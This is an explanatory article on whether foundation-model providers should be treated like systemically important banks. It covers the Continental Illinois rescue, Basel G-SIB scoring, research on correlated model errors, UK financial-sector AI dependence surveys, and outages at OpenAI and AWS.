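# Systemically important AI providers and "too big to fail" foundation models

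## Too big to fail: from banks to AI providers

A systemically important firm is one whose failure would seriously disrupt a whole system, such as a country's payments or its hospitals. Regulators developed the idea for banks, but it may also fit the few companies that sell access to foundation models, the large AI models that other businesses adapt for many tasks. The older phrase "too big to fail" describes a firm whose collapse would do so much damage that people expect the state to rescue it. A firm can be systemically important without anyone expecting a rescue, and much of the argument about AI providers depends on this distinction.

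### The rescue of Continental Illinois

The phrase "too big to fail" took hold in 1984 with the rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank and one of the largest in the United States. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, state law barred the bank from opening branches, so it had few small depositors and borrowed heavily on the money markets. It also bought a large volume of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that lent recklessly and failed in 1982. Rumors that Continental would fail too set off a run around May 7, 1984, and within ten days creditors had withdrawn roughly 30 percent of its funding. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, then guaranteed all of the bank's creditors, including uninsured ones. The FDIC later took an 80 percent stake in the parent company and eventually put its own loss at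 about $1.1 billion.

Regulators acted because they feared for other banks. Continental provided services to hundreds of them, and at least 180 had substantial exposures to it. How far the damage would have spread is less certain, since studies of other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected contagion. At a congressional hearing, the Comptroller of the Currency, a senior bank regulator, admitted that the government had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that the country now had "a new kind of bank", called too big to fail. Regulators had bailed out several banks on similar reasoning before the practice had that name, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Origins of Too Big to Fail*.

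Continental's shareholders lost their investments and its managers lost their jobs, but the rescue spared its creditors. The lasting objection is that lenders who expect the state to repay them have little reason to charge a risky bank more or to take their money elsewhere. Critics said at the time that such banks could borrow more cheaply than their rivals and would take bigger risks. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will probably bear the loss.

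In 1991 Congress made rescues harder. The FDIC now needed approval from its own board, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president, before it could protect uninsured creditors for the sake of financial stability. Wall (2016) observed in *Notes from the Vault* that too big to fail nevertheless persisted through the 2008 financial crisis. Congress tried again with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created a federal process for winding down systemically important financial firms, put them under closer supervision and required large banks to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly dismantling.

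### How regulators pick out a systemically important bank

In November 2011, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, responded by naming the first global systemically important banks. It updates the list every November. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international banking standards, sets the scoring method. Its current rulebook chapter, *Global systemically important banks*, weights five categories equally.

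| Category | Weight | What the Committee counts | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | Total exposures | Other banks cannot quickly take over a large share of activity |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | Assets and liabilities within the financial system; securities outstanding | Distress spreads through contractual obligations |
| Substitutability | 20% | Assets held in custody; payments; underwriting; trading volume | Customers of a dominant service struggle to find it elsewhere |
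| Complexity | 20% | Privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to price; securities held for trading or sale | Winding down the bank takes more time and money |
| Cross-border activity | 20% | Claims and liabilities abroad | Damage spreads more widely and authorities find it harder to coordinate |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, and a bank that scores above 130 joins the list. Supervisors can use their judgment to add banks with lower scores. The score reflects how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so a prudent bank can rank above a reckless one.

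The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) sets out four consequences of designation. The bank must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. It must also meet a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity, which includes debt that can take losses if the bank fails. It needs a resolution plan, which regulators assess regularly, and it faces higher expectations for risk management and internal controls. The newest list, released on November 25, 2026, sorts 29 banks into "buckets" with rising capital surcharges. Sixteen are in the lowest bucket and JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas moved up one bucket and its surcharge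 will rise to 2 percent, while that of the Japanese bank MUFG falls to 1 percent.

### Why a few companies supply the models

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, describe foundation models as large AI models trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to various tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. The provider is the company that develops such a model and sells access to it. Often another company, the cloud host, owns the computers that run the model. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft was the exclusive cloud supplier for OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT.

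Their explanation for the small number of providers starts with costs. Before it earns anything from a model, a provider must pay for the computing power, data and skilled staff to train it. One estimate put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Once the model is trained, each answer costs little. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of one answer and q the number of answers, the average cost is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. With a fixed cost of $100 million, a company that supplies ten billion answers has to recover one cent on each. A rival with the same fixed cost that supplies one billion has to recover ten cents on each, so it must charge more or lose money.

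Foundation models also have economies of scope. The same model, with minor changes, can plan a holiday or check code for errors, so one company can serve many industries more cheaply than several specialized companies could. Shortages of computing power and experienced engineers make it even harder for new companies to enter the market.

Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind them. In a leaked memo of May 2023, a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting defense against openly released models. Vipra and Korinek answered that small models trained to imitate the output of the leading models had not matched their breadth. Even if they are right, customers would depend on the few leading companies only for tasks that need the most capable models. A bank could still choose among many suppliers for a simpler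 task such as sorting emails.

### Four ways a provider can fail its customers

A bank might rely on one model in two places. Its customer-service assistant sends questions directly to the provider, and its loan department uses a vendor's software that sends applicants' documents to the same provider. The bank has a contract with the vendor but may not know which model the vendor uses.

During an AI provider's outage, a bank customer with a blocked card gets no answer from the assistant and joins a telephone queue, which is long because other customers have done the same. Loan applications stall too, though the bank's staff see only an error in the vendor's product. If the fault lies with the cloud host, a backup model running in the same data centers could be down as well.

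A flaw in the model is harder to notice, because the service keeps running. Vipra and Korinek warn that products built on a model can inherit its biases and errors, that these may go unnoticed until the product is in use, and that attackers could introduce some of them by tampering with the training data. They treat this as a risk of homogenization, Bommasani and colleagues' term for many applications coming to rely on the same few models. If the model misreads payslips in a certain format, the vendor's software understates some applicants' income, and the bank turns down people it should have accepted. Other banks using the same software may make the same mistake. Once someone finds the fault, the bank has to review past decisions as well as repair the system.

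A provider can also withdraw access on purpose. Vipra and Korinek point out that it may have a motive to do so once its own products compete with its customers' products. If the provider cuts off the loan-software vendor, the bank loses a working product over a dispute it had no part in. A government order could have the same effect, as could a provider retiring an old model or a cloud host ceasing to offer it. The bank may get some notice, but it has to find a replacement rather than wait for engineers to restore the service.

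Insolvency, finally, means that the provider cannot pay its debts. The service need not stop that day, since a court-appointed administrator or a buyer may want to keep the revenue. The following weeks are more dangerous, because engineers leave and security holes stay open. The cloud host, which is probably owed money, may also stop supplying computing power. The bank's customer might notice nothing at first, and then encounter an outage or an error that no one is left to fix.

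### Scoring a provider like a bank

The law review article *Systemically Important Technology* proposes identifying critical technology firms with tests from finance, including size, interconnectedness and substitutability. Its examples are mostly platforms such as Google and Facebook, but the tests are worth applying to a model provider.

The size criterion used for banks works poorly for AI providers if size means money or staff. The article's best example is Zoom, the video-conferencing company, which had only about 4,400 employees at the start of 2021, yet most large businesses, universities and schools could hardly have functioned without it during the pandemic. For a model provider, the closest counterpart to a bank's total exposures would be its share of all requests, weighted by what depends on the answers. A thousand requests from a hospital ward may matter more than a million requests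 for birthday poems. This weighting requires judgment, so the figure would be much less exact than a sum in euros.

To measure a bank's interconnectedness, the Basel Committee counts what the bank owes other financial institutions and what they owe it. An AI provider's connections include its direct customers, everyone who uses software those customers have built, and the cloud and chip companies the provider relies on. The provider's contracts cover its customers and suppliers but do not show who uses the customers' software, so a count of contracts would miss a bank's loan department that uses a vendor's software.

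Substitutability fits AI providers best, since other firms build on payments and custody services much as they do on a model. But the Basel formula would give it too little weight. In 2013 the Basel Committee found that banks dominant in payments, custody or underwriting were scoring higher than it had intended, and it capped the category at 500 points. A firm at that cap, with nothing in the other four categories, would average 100 and fall short of the 130 it needs to make the list. The Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on the methodology in October, so the formula may change.

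In the bank formula, complexity stands for the time and cost of winding a firm up. A provider's complexity would come mainly from its ties to large technology companies, which may be its investors, suppliers and competitors at once. Vipra and Korinek raise a different kind of complexity. They note that developers discover some of a model's capabilities only after training, and conclude that the systemic risks have no easily identifiable bounds. The concern is fair, but it fits this category only loosely because it has more to do with how a model might go wrong than with how long a bankruptcy would take.

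Cross-border activity also needs a new measure. A provider can serve customers in many countries from data centers in a few, so its foreign assets and debts would understate its reach. The share of use outside its home country would be better. The Committee's concern about coordination still applies, because a bank supervisor abroad would have little influence over a bankruptcy court in the provider's home country, or over a home government that decided to restrict access to a model.

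### Where the comparison breaks down

Bank failures spread through debts and fear. When a bank cannot repay its creditors, they lose money and some may fail in turn. Depositors who see this coming withdraw their money, and because the bank has lent most of it to others, a run can cause the failure of a bank that might otherwise have survived. A model provider holds no deposits, and customers who leave do not, at least at first, worsen the service for those who stay. Its failures spread through shared dependence, so a hospital and a bank that owe each other nothing can lose the same tool at the same time. If all the customers then redirected their requests to a rival provider at once, they could overload that provider, which would resemble a run. Providers also borrow, and a bankrupt one would pass losses to its lenders as a bank does, but repaying those lenders would not restore the service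 to its customers.

Extra capital addresses only a small part of the problem. It lets an AI provider absorb larger losses before becoming insolvent, just as it does for a bank, but it does not bring a data center back online or correct a model's misreading of a payslip. Dealing with those failures requires spare computing capacity, a second supplier, staff who can still do the work by hand, and tests that catch errors early.

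Insolvency is in one respect less final for an AI provider than for a bank. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files, and another company with suitable hardware can run a copy after the original owner has gone. A failed bank leaves nothing quite like this behind, since much of what it sold was confidence in its own promises. A resolution plan for a provider could therefore start by ensuring that someone else holds a copy and has the machines and the legal right to run it. The legal right would be hard to secure, because the weights would be among the most valuable assets in the bankruptcy and creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might prefer to keep the model private. A preserved copy would also keep any flaws the original had.

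Moral hazard also takes a different form with AI providers. The Continental rescue gave lenders less reason to worry about risk. Investors in a provider might come to count on a rescue too, but the provider's customers are also tempted to go without a backup. A backup costs money every month, and a bank that has an outage at the same time as its competitors loses few customers to them and can blame the supplier. Each bank may sensibly skip the backup, which leaves the system without one. The Basel Committee describes the same problem among banks, where choices that are rational for each bank can be bad for the system as a whole.

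The last difference is how quickly a customer can switch. A bank may need only minutes to redirect its software's requests to a second model, but that model may give different answers to the same questions, whereas a payment through a second bank is still the same payment. The bank's staff wrote their instructions for the first model and may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on the bank's own data). They also chose settings to suit its typical errors, such as how suspicious a payment must look before the system blocks it. The bank needs to test all of this again with the new model. Vipra and Korinek already doubted in 2023 that businesses built on one model could easily move to another. A bank can switch quickly if it has tested a second model in advance. Otherwise, it must either wait or run an untested system on its customers' loans.

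## Do systems built on the same model fail together? Research from 2021 to 2026

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) warned of homogenization by comparing a foundation model to a part used in many cars or airplanes, where one manufacturing fault can do damage across whole industries. They wrote that a bias or failure of service in the model itself, rather than in something a customer built on top of it, "could ripple outwards" in the same way.

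But they added that "homogenization is not inevitable," since developers can widen the range of perspectives in their training data. They also acknowledged that a company adapting a model might remove a fault, and they called for research on whether similar training data cause uniform failures. Most research since then has addressed that question, which concerns flaws in a model's answers. Researchers have paid much less attention to service failures, though either kind of failure can affect every company that shares the model.

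### One hundred firms and one model

Suppose each of 100 firms has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in any given year. If the failures are independent, an average of two firms fail each year, and the probability that ten or more fail in the same year is about 3 in 100,000. Now suppose all 100 firms depend on one model, which has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and nothing else can cause them to fail. The average is still two firms a year, but all 100 fail together once every 50 years on average, and none fail in the other years.

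Each firm faces the same 2 percent risk in both cases, so it cannot tell from its own record which case applies. Failures that coincide usually do more damage than the same number spread over time. If only two lenders stop working at once, for example, their applicants can still go to the other 98.

This can happen even when only some of a sector's firms share a model. If 40 of the firms share the model and the other 60 fail independently, the average remains two failures a year, but the probability of ten or more is about 2 percent, almost 600 times what it was under independence. If 20 of the 40 have a fallback that works whenever the model fails, the average drops to 1.6 and a model failure brings down 20 firms instead of 40, but the probability of ten or more failures barely changes. At least 31 of the 40 would need a fallback for a model failure alone to bring down fewer than ten firms.

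The backups may be less reliable than this. If all 20 run on a second model, and that model fails half the times the first one does, there is a 1 percent chance each year that 40 firms fail together and a 1 percent chance that 20 do. A backup's value therefore depends on how often the two models fail together, which no firm can work out from either model's own failure rate.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

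In the 100-firm example, sharing a model does harm only when the model fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it doesn't fail. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have the candidates ranked by its own recruiter or by a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

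In an invented example, two firms are hiring from three candidates worth 10, 2 and 0. A recruiter ranks the candidates correctly 70 percent of the time and randomly otherwise, while an algorithm ranks them correctly 80 percent of the time and randomly otherwise. If both firms use recruiters, their hires are worth 5.65 on average. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 6.03 and its rival's falls to 5.41. The rival can then raise its own average by switching too, which leaves both firms at 5.60. Neither gains by switching back, though both do slightly worse than when they used recruiters.

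When two firms share an algorithm, the second firm no longer corrects the first one's mistakes. With two independent recruiters, the best candidate goes unhired only if both rankings are wrong, which happens 3 percent of the time. With a shared algorithm, the best candidate goes unhired whenever the single ranking puts them last, which happens 6.7 percent of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such cases exist for any level of recruiter accuracy, provided that two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list must still be better on average than that list's second choice. A firm hiring second would then rather use a new ranking than take the runner-up from the list its competitor used. Second, the firm hiring second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates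 are left.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the recruiters. A firm whose rival uses it would rather stay independent. They then raise the algorithm's accuracy until the firm does equally well with either. At that point the extra accuracy has only made up for the lost independence, and the firm faces a stronger competitor than when both used recruiters, so the two firms' hires are worse in total. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, both firms adopt it, and their hires remain worse in total than if both had used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

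The loss may be small, and in the invented case it is less than 1 percent. Raghavan returned to the subject with the philosopher Hedden. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they describe the 2021 gap as modest and dependent on particular conditions. They also doubt that separate decision-makers err independently, since recruiters share biases and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. A single algorithm could also pool many judgments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a pooled algorithm chose the best hires, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They concede that pooling may be impractical because collecting all the information costs money. Pooling would also leave everyone dependent on one system, so it would not protect them from an outage.

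The well-known 2021 result has limited relevance to AI providers because it concerns firms that compete for the same people. A hospital and a bank that use the same model do not compete in this way, so any risk they share has to come from the model's errors or downtime.

### Measuring whether systems fail the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. They wanted to know whether shared components lead to outcome homogenization, where many systems fail the same person more often than independent errors would. Their measure is

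H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

where f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, f₂ that of the second, and so on. A value of 1 is what independence predicts, and anything higher means that failures pile up on the same people.

Suppose two lenders screen the same 1,000 applicants and each wrongly rejects 100. Each has a failure rate of 10 percent, so if their errors were independent, we would expect both to reject 1 percent, or ten people. If they actually have 40 wrongful rejections in common, H is 4. But this ratio is a poor guide to the amount of harm. If each lender wrongly rejects only ten people, and they are the same ten, H rises to 100 even though fewer people go without a loan from either. Anyone using H should also look at the number of people both lenders wrongly reject.

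The researchers first tested the effect of shared training data, using German records of 1,000 credit contracts and US census survey data on 3.6 million people. With the census data, for example, they trained separate models to predict whether a person had a job, how the person's income compared with the poverty line, and whether the person had health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each learned from a different sample of the same population. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, but overall error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. Exceptions included some runs in which separate samples produced as much homogenization or more. The effect was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups.

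The researchers then studied shared foundation models. They adapted CLIP, an image model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and RoBERTa, a language model, to classify text in four tasks. They expected systems that kept more of the original model to show more homogenization.

| How they built the systems | What they changed in the foundation model | Result for images | Result for text |
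|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Nothing; they trained a simple classifier on its output | Second most homogeneous | Most homogeneous |
| BitFit | Less than 0.1 percent of its parameters | Not tested | About the same as fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | All of its parameters | Least homogeneous | About the same as BitFit |
| Training from scratch | They used no foundation model | Most homogeneous | Not tested |

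The text results mostly fit the prediction, but the image results partly contradict it because the systems with no foundation model in common were the most homogeneous. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these systems picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid. The number of shared parameters also predicted homogenization poorly, since BitFit kept nearly all parameters shared but homogenized no more than fine-tuning.

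Probing, which leaves a shared model's parameters unchanged, was the more homogeneous way of using the model in both sets of tests. A bank that only sends questions to a provider's model also leaves its parameters unchanged. The similarity is a reason for concern, but only weak evidence, because the study did not test a modern chatbot with written instructions. In 2023 Toups, Bommasani and others examined systems already in use, rather than laboratory models, and also reported homogeneous outcomes.

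Whether this harms more people or just different people depends on the setting. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without work however employers rank the candidates. A shared algorithm may change who those ten are. This argument is weaker for lending, because a bank can usually lend to everyone who meets its standard. A second lender that makes different mistakes may therefore serve people the first wrongly turned away.

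### Wrong answers across providers

By 2025, the more pressing question was whether models from different companies also fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. It left out correct answers because two good models will agree most of the time just by being right.

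On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance.

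These figures give the chance that two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas the 100-firm example needs the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. They still help show whether a second model would expose the first one's errors. If two models disagree, a bank can send the case to a member of staff, but if they agree on a wrong answer, the bank gets no sign of the error.

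Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a shared company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company mattered more than accuracy. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A bank that bought both models would have got nearly the same mistakes from each.

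The researchers also simulated a job market with real résumés. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random, used it to rank applicants for the same kind of job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, that share would have been 0.75 to the twentieth power, or 0.3 percent. Some of these applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. When each firm had one post to fill, the newest models led to the best hires even though they resembled one another more than models picked at random, so better accuracy can outweigh some loss of diversity.

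Garg then co-wrote *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which challenges this kind of measurement. It argues that models may agree simply because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If their errors fall at random, both will be wrong on 4 percent of questions. If the same fifth of the questions is too hard for both, they will both be wrong on 20 percent, and will look closely related only because of the difficulty of those questions. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

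Their second experiment suggested the opposite. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated because the method attributed every shared mistake to question difficulty. The resemblance appeared only after they added other companies' models. They could not settle the question for HELM, but on the Hugging Face leaderboard they found clusters that followed model families and developers, and concluded that some monoculture was real.

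A bank can choose a backup model before this argument is settled. If both models misread a payslip, the applicant loses the loan whether the cause is shared training data or bad printing. The cause matters more when the bank tries to fix the problem. A model trained on different data might help if shared training data is the cause, but a badly printed payslip probably needs a person to check it.

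### What a second provider adds

There is a limit to how much a bank can gain by adding models, and Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put it in a formula. Suppose N models each deviate from the right action with variance σ², and the average correlation between their deviations is ρ. The variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. To estimate the second part, the researchers gave seven models 64 invented trading situations and removed the part of each decision that a simple response to mispricing would explain. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for a group, so adding any number of similar models would have removed only about half of it.

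More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. The study compared only 21 pairs of models, so it could easily have missed a moderate provider effect. The similarity was not always harmful. In a simulated market, more AI traders brought prices closer to their true value as long as the information was accurate. When every AI trader read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline.

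If the provider's name is a weak guide to which models fail together, buyers need another one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether file compression could help. They had 38 models respond to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than separately, after correcting for length and mix of characters. Responses that compress well together share patterns that a reader might not notice. Pairs with less in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten separate benchmarks, though the link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Differences in the responses' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers accounted for the compression results. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity and deciding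 by majority vote gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Buying a second model can evidently add some diversity, but the buyer has to test for it.

Shared weaknesses also help attackers. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest number of distinct attacks that will compromise a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models. For a group of ten, a score of 0.1 means that a single attack can compromise them all, and a score of 1 means that each needs its own. They then trained different models on the outputs of one "teacher" model, a common practice called distillation. After this training, fewer attacks were needed to compromise the group, and in a group of small models the score fell further than the models' individual resistance did. A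 bank's two suppliers may therefore have inherited the same weakness from a third company with which the bank has no contract.

A second provider may still be worth having as a backup during outages, which none of these experiments tested. They measured wrong answers, similar trades and successful attacks, but did not estimate the financial damage. The Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes, but one could still have replaced the other during an outage if they ran in separate data centers. Before relying on a second provider, a bank would have to compare the two models' mistakes and check that the providers do not share a cloud host.

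## How dependent firms have become, and what outages have shown, 2024 to 2026

A failure at an AI provider does little damage if few firms use that provider, or if they use it only for minor tasks. Financial supervisors had a head start in measuring this dependence because they already collected data on banks' outside suppliers. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, or FSB, named reliance on a few outside suppliers as one of four main ways AI could make the financial system more fragile. The others were similar trading behavior, cyberattacks and poorly understood or badly managed models.

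The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divided the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few companies also dominate cloud computing. A bank that buys an application also depends on the other four layers, usually without a contract with the companies in them.

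Some technology companies work in several layers of the AI supply chain and sell the parts as a bundle, which can make it hard for customers to switch providers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make switching easier because a bank can run them on its own computers. But the FSB found that closed models generally performed better and had more users.

### Three questions about one bank's model

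The FSB suggests judging a supplier by criticality, concentration and substitutability. Suppose a bank uses a provider's model to review 10,000 suspicious payments a day, and its staff could review only 2,000 without it.

A service is critical if its failure could seriously impair the bank's viability, its essential operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. The supervisor would therefore consider how the effects of an outage grow over time. After an hour, about 330 payments are waiting, which is an inconvenience. After three days, the backlog is 24,000, and customers are missing rent payments and wages.

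To measure concentration, the supervisor would count the bank's other critical services that rely on the same provider, including those it buys through vendors. It would then ask other banks for the same count. If 12 of a country's 20 banks depend on the provider for critical work, their size also matters. The FSB proposes measuring the share of the financial sector's assets that such firms hold.

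Substitutability depends on the time and cost of switching. The bank might switch in minutes if it had a tested backup, but otherwise it might need six weeks, which would be too long to help in a three-day outage.

Unlike the Basel Committee, the FSB sets no weights or passing score, so the supervisor has to judge how the answers combine. For example, a provider that 12 banks use for critical work is a modest risk if all 12 can replace it in minutes, but a serious one if they all need six weeks.

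Supervisors have made little progress in assessing how much firms depend on AI suppliers. When the FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization responded. Many kept track of firms' outside AI suppliers, but only a few assessed how critical the services were, and those few tended to rely on the firms' own ratings. The FSB found little evidence that any authority was examining in depth how easily the services could be replaced.

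### What UK firms reported

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have published some of the most detailed figures on how much firms depend on outside AI suppliers. These suppliers provided 17 percent of the AI systems that firms reported in 2022 and 33 percent in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The regulators released their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reported its main results.

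| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rated highly material, meaning most important to them | 16% | 7% |
| Highly material systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Top three companies' share of the cloud suppliers firms named | 73% | 79% |

Firms rated a smaller share of their AI systems highly material in 2026 than in 2024, but outside suppliers provided more of the highly material ones. In 2024, a system from an outside supplier was about as likely to be rated highly material as one built in-house. By 2026, it was almost 1.8 times as likely. Most of the AI that firms buy is still for less important tasks.

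The regulators warned against comparing the years too closely. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security*. In 2026, 196 firms responded, but only 105 completed the full questionnaire. The firms also rated their own systems. Ten firms accounted for 43 percent of the systems reported in 2026, so buying decisions at a few large companies could shift the totals. The 2026 cloud figure also covers other computing suppliers, so part of its rise may come from the broader category.

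Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about their own. Wraight reports that in 2026, 24 percent of firms said they had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77 percent for their own, and 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A contract can entitle a bank to compensation after an outage, but the bank can't learn from it whether its backup model runs in the same data center as its main one.

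When UK firms named their model suppliers in 2024, the top three accounted for 44 percent of mentions, up from 18 percent in 2022. A small trial counts as much in these figures as a system that answers every customer. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 percent of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's and 35 percent Anthropic's, so at least 33 percent must use both OpenAI's and Google's. Using two suppliers is better than relying on one, but the second isn't necessarily a backup, since a firm may use one model to write software and the other to answer customers. Nearly half of the regulators surveyed also used OpenAI, so an outage could slow some of the authorities that would have to respond to it.

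The way firms use the models still limits the damage from an outage. DIGIT reports that 80 percent of the UK firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2 percent let them act with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as making trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. In most firms a person could still take over, as long as the firm keeps staff who know the work.

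### Exposure through borrowers and investors

A bank that buys no AI can still be exposed to its risks. Weistroffer (2026) examined this for the European Central Bank (ECB) in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the research found that financial firms are also exposed through other companies whose businesses AI is changing. For example, a bank might have lent to an online retailer that uses a model to handle orders. A day's outage is unlikely to make the retailer miss a loan payment, but losing the model for months might. About 20 percent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up roughly 6.5 percentage points in a year.

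The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that common technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together. It also described AI financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a model provider, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) noted that such deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

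Circular financing makes providers more like banks. An outage spreads through firms' shared use of a provider, but an insolvency could also spread through investments and debts, as regulators feared with Continental Illinois. If a chipmaker had invested in a provider that bought its chips, the provider's insolvency would wipe out that investment and remove a large customer at the same time. Lenders who had relied on the chipmaker's sales figures might then find that its sales to other customers were too small to repay them. This has not happened so far. The Bank of England found that the UK financial system had been resilient and that spillovers between markets had been limited.

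### Outages at a provider and at its suppliers

On June 10, 2025, OpenAI had one of its longest outages, which lasted more than ten hours and affected users around the world. In its incident report, OpenAI traced the cause to a routine operating-system update that took many of the servers running its models off the network. At the worst point, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and about 25 percent of requests from other companies' software failed.

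OpenAI published no count of customers who switched to a rival, but an earlier outage suggests that some users do switch. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT went down for several hours, and Anthropic's Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed the same morning. The news site TechCrunch speculated that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two. A surge of that kind could turn one company's outage into a wider one.

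Outages have also measurably affected markets. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. It found that during outages trading volume fell, especially for companies with fresh news, and returns varied less. Some investors apparently traded less when they could not ask the model about the news. The FSB cited the study as an early example of how researchers might track such effects.

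The largest recent cloud failure began late on October 19, 2025, US Pacific time, at Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Amazon's summary of the event, two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in Virginia, so other software could no longer find it. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but so many other AWS services depended on the database that full recovery took almost 15 hours. The payment app Venmo and customers of Britain's Lloyds Bank had problems. Perplexity also went down, and its users could not avoid the outage by switching among the models it offers from several companies, because Perplexity itself was hosted on AWS.

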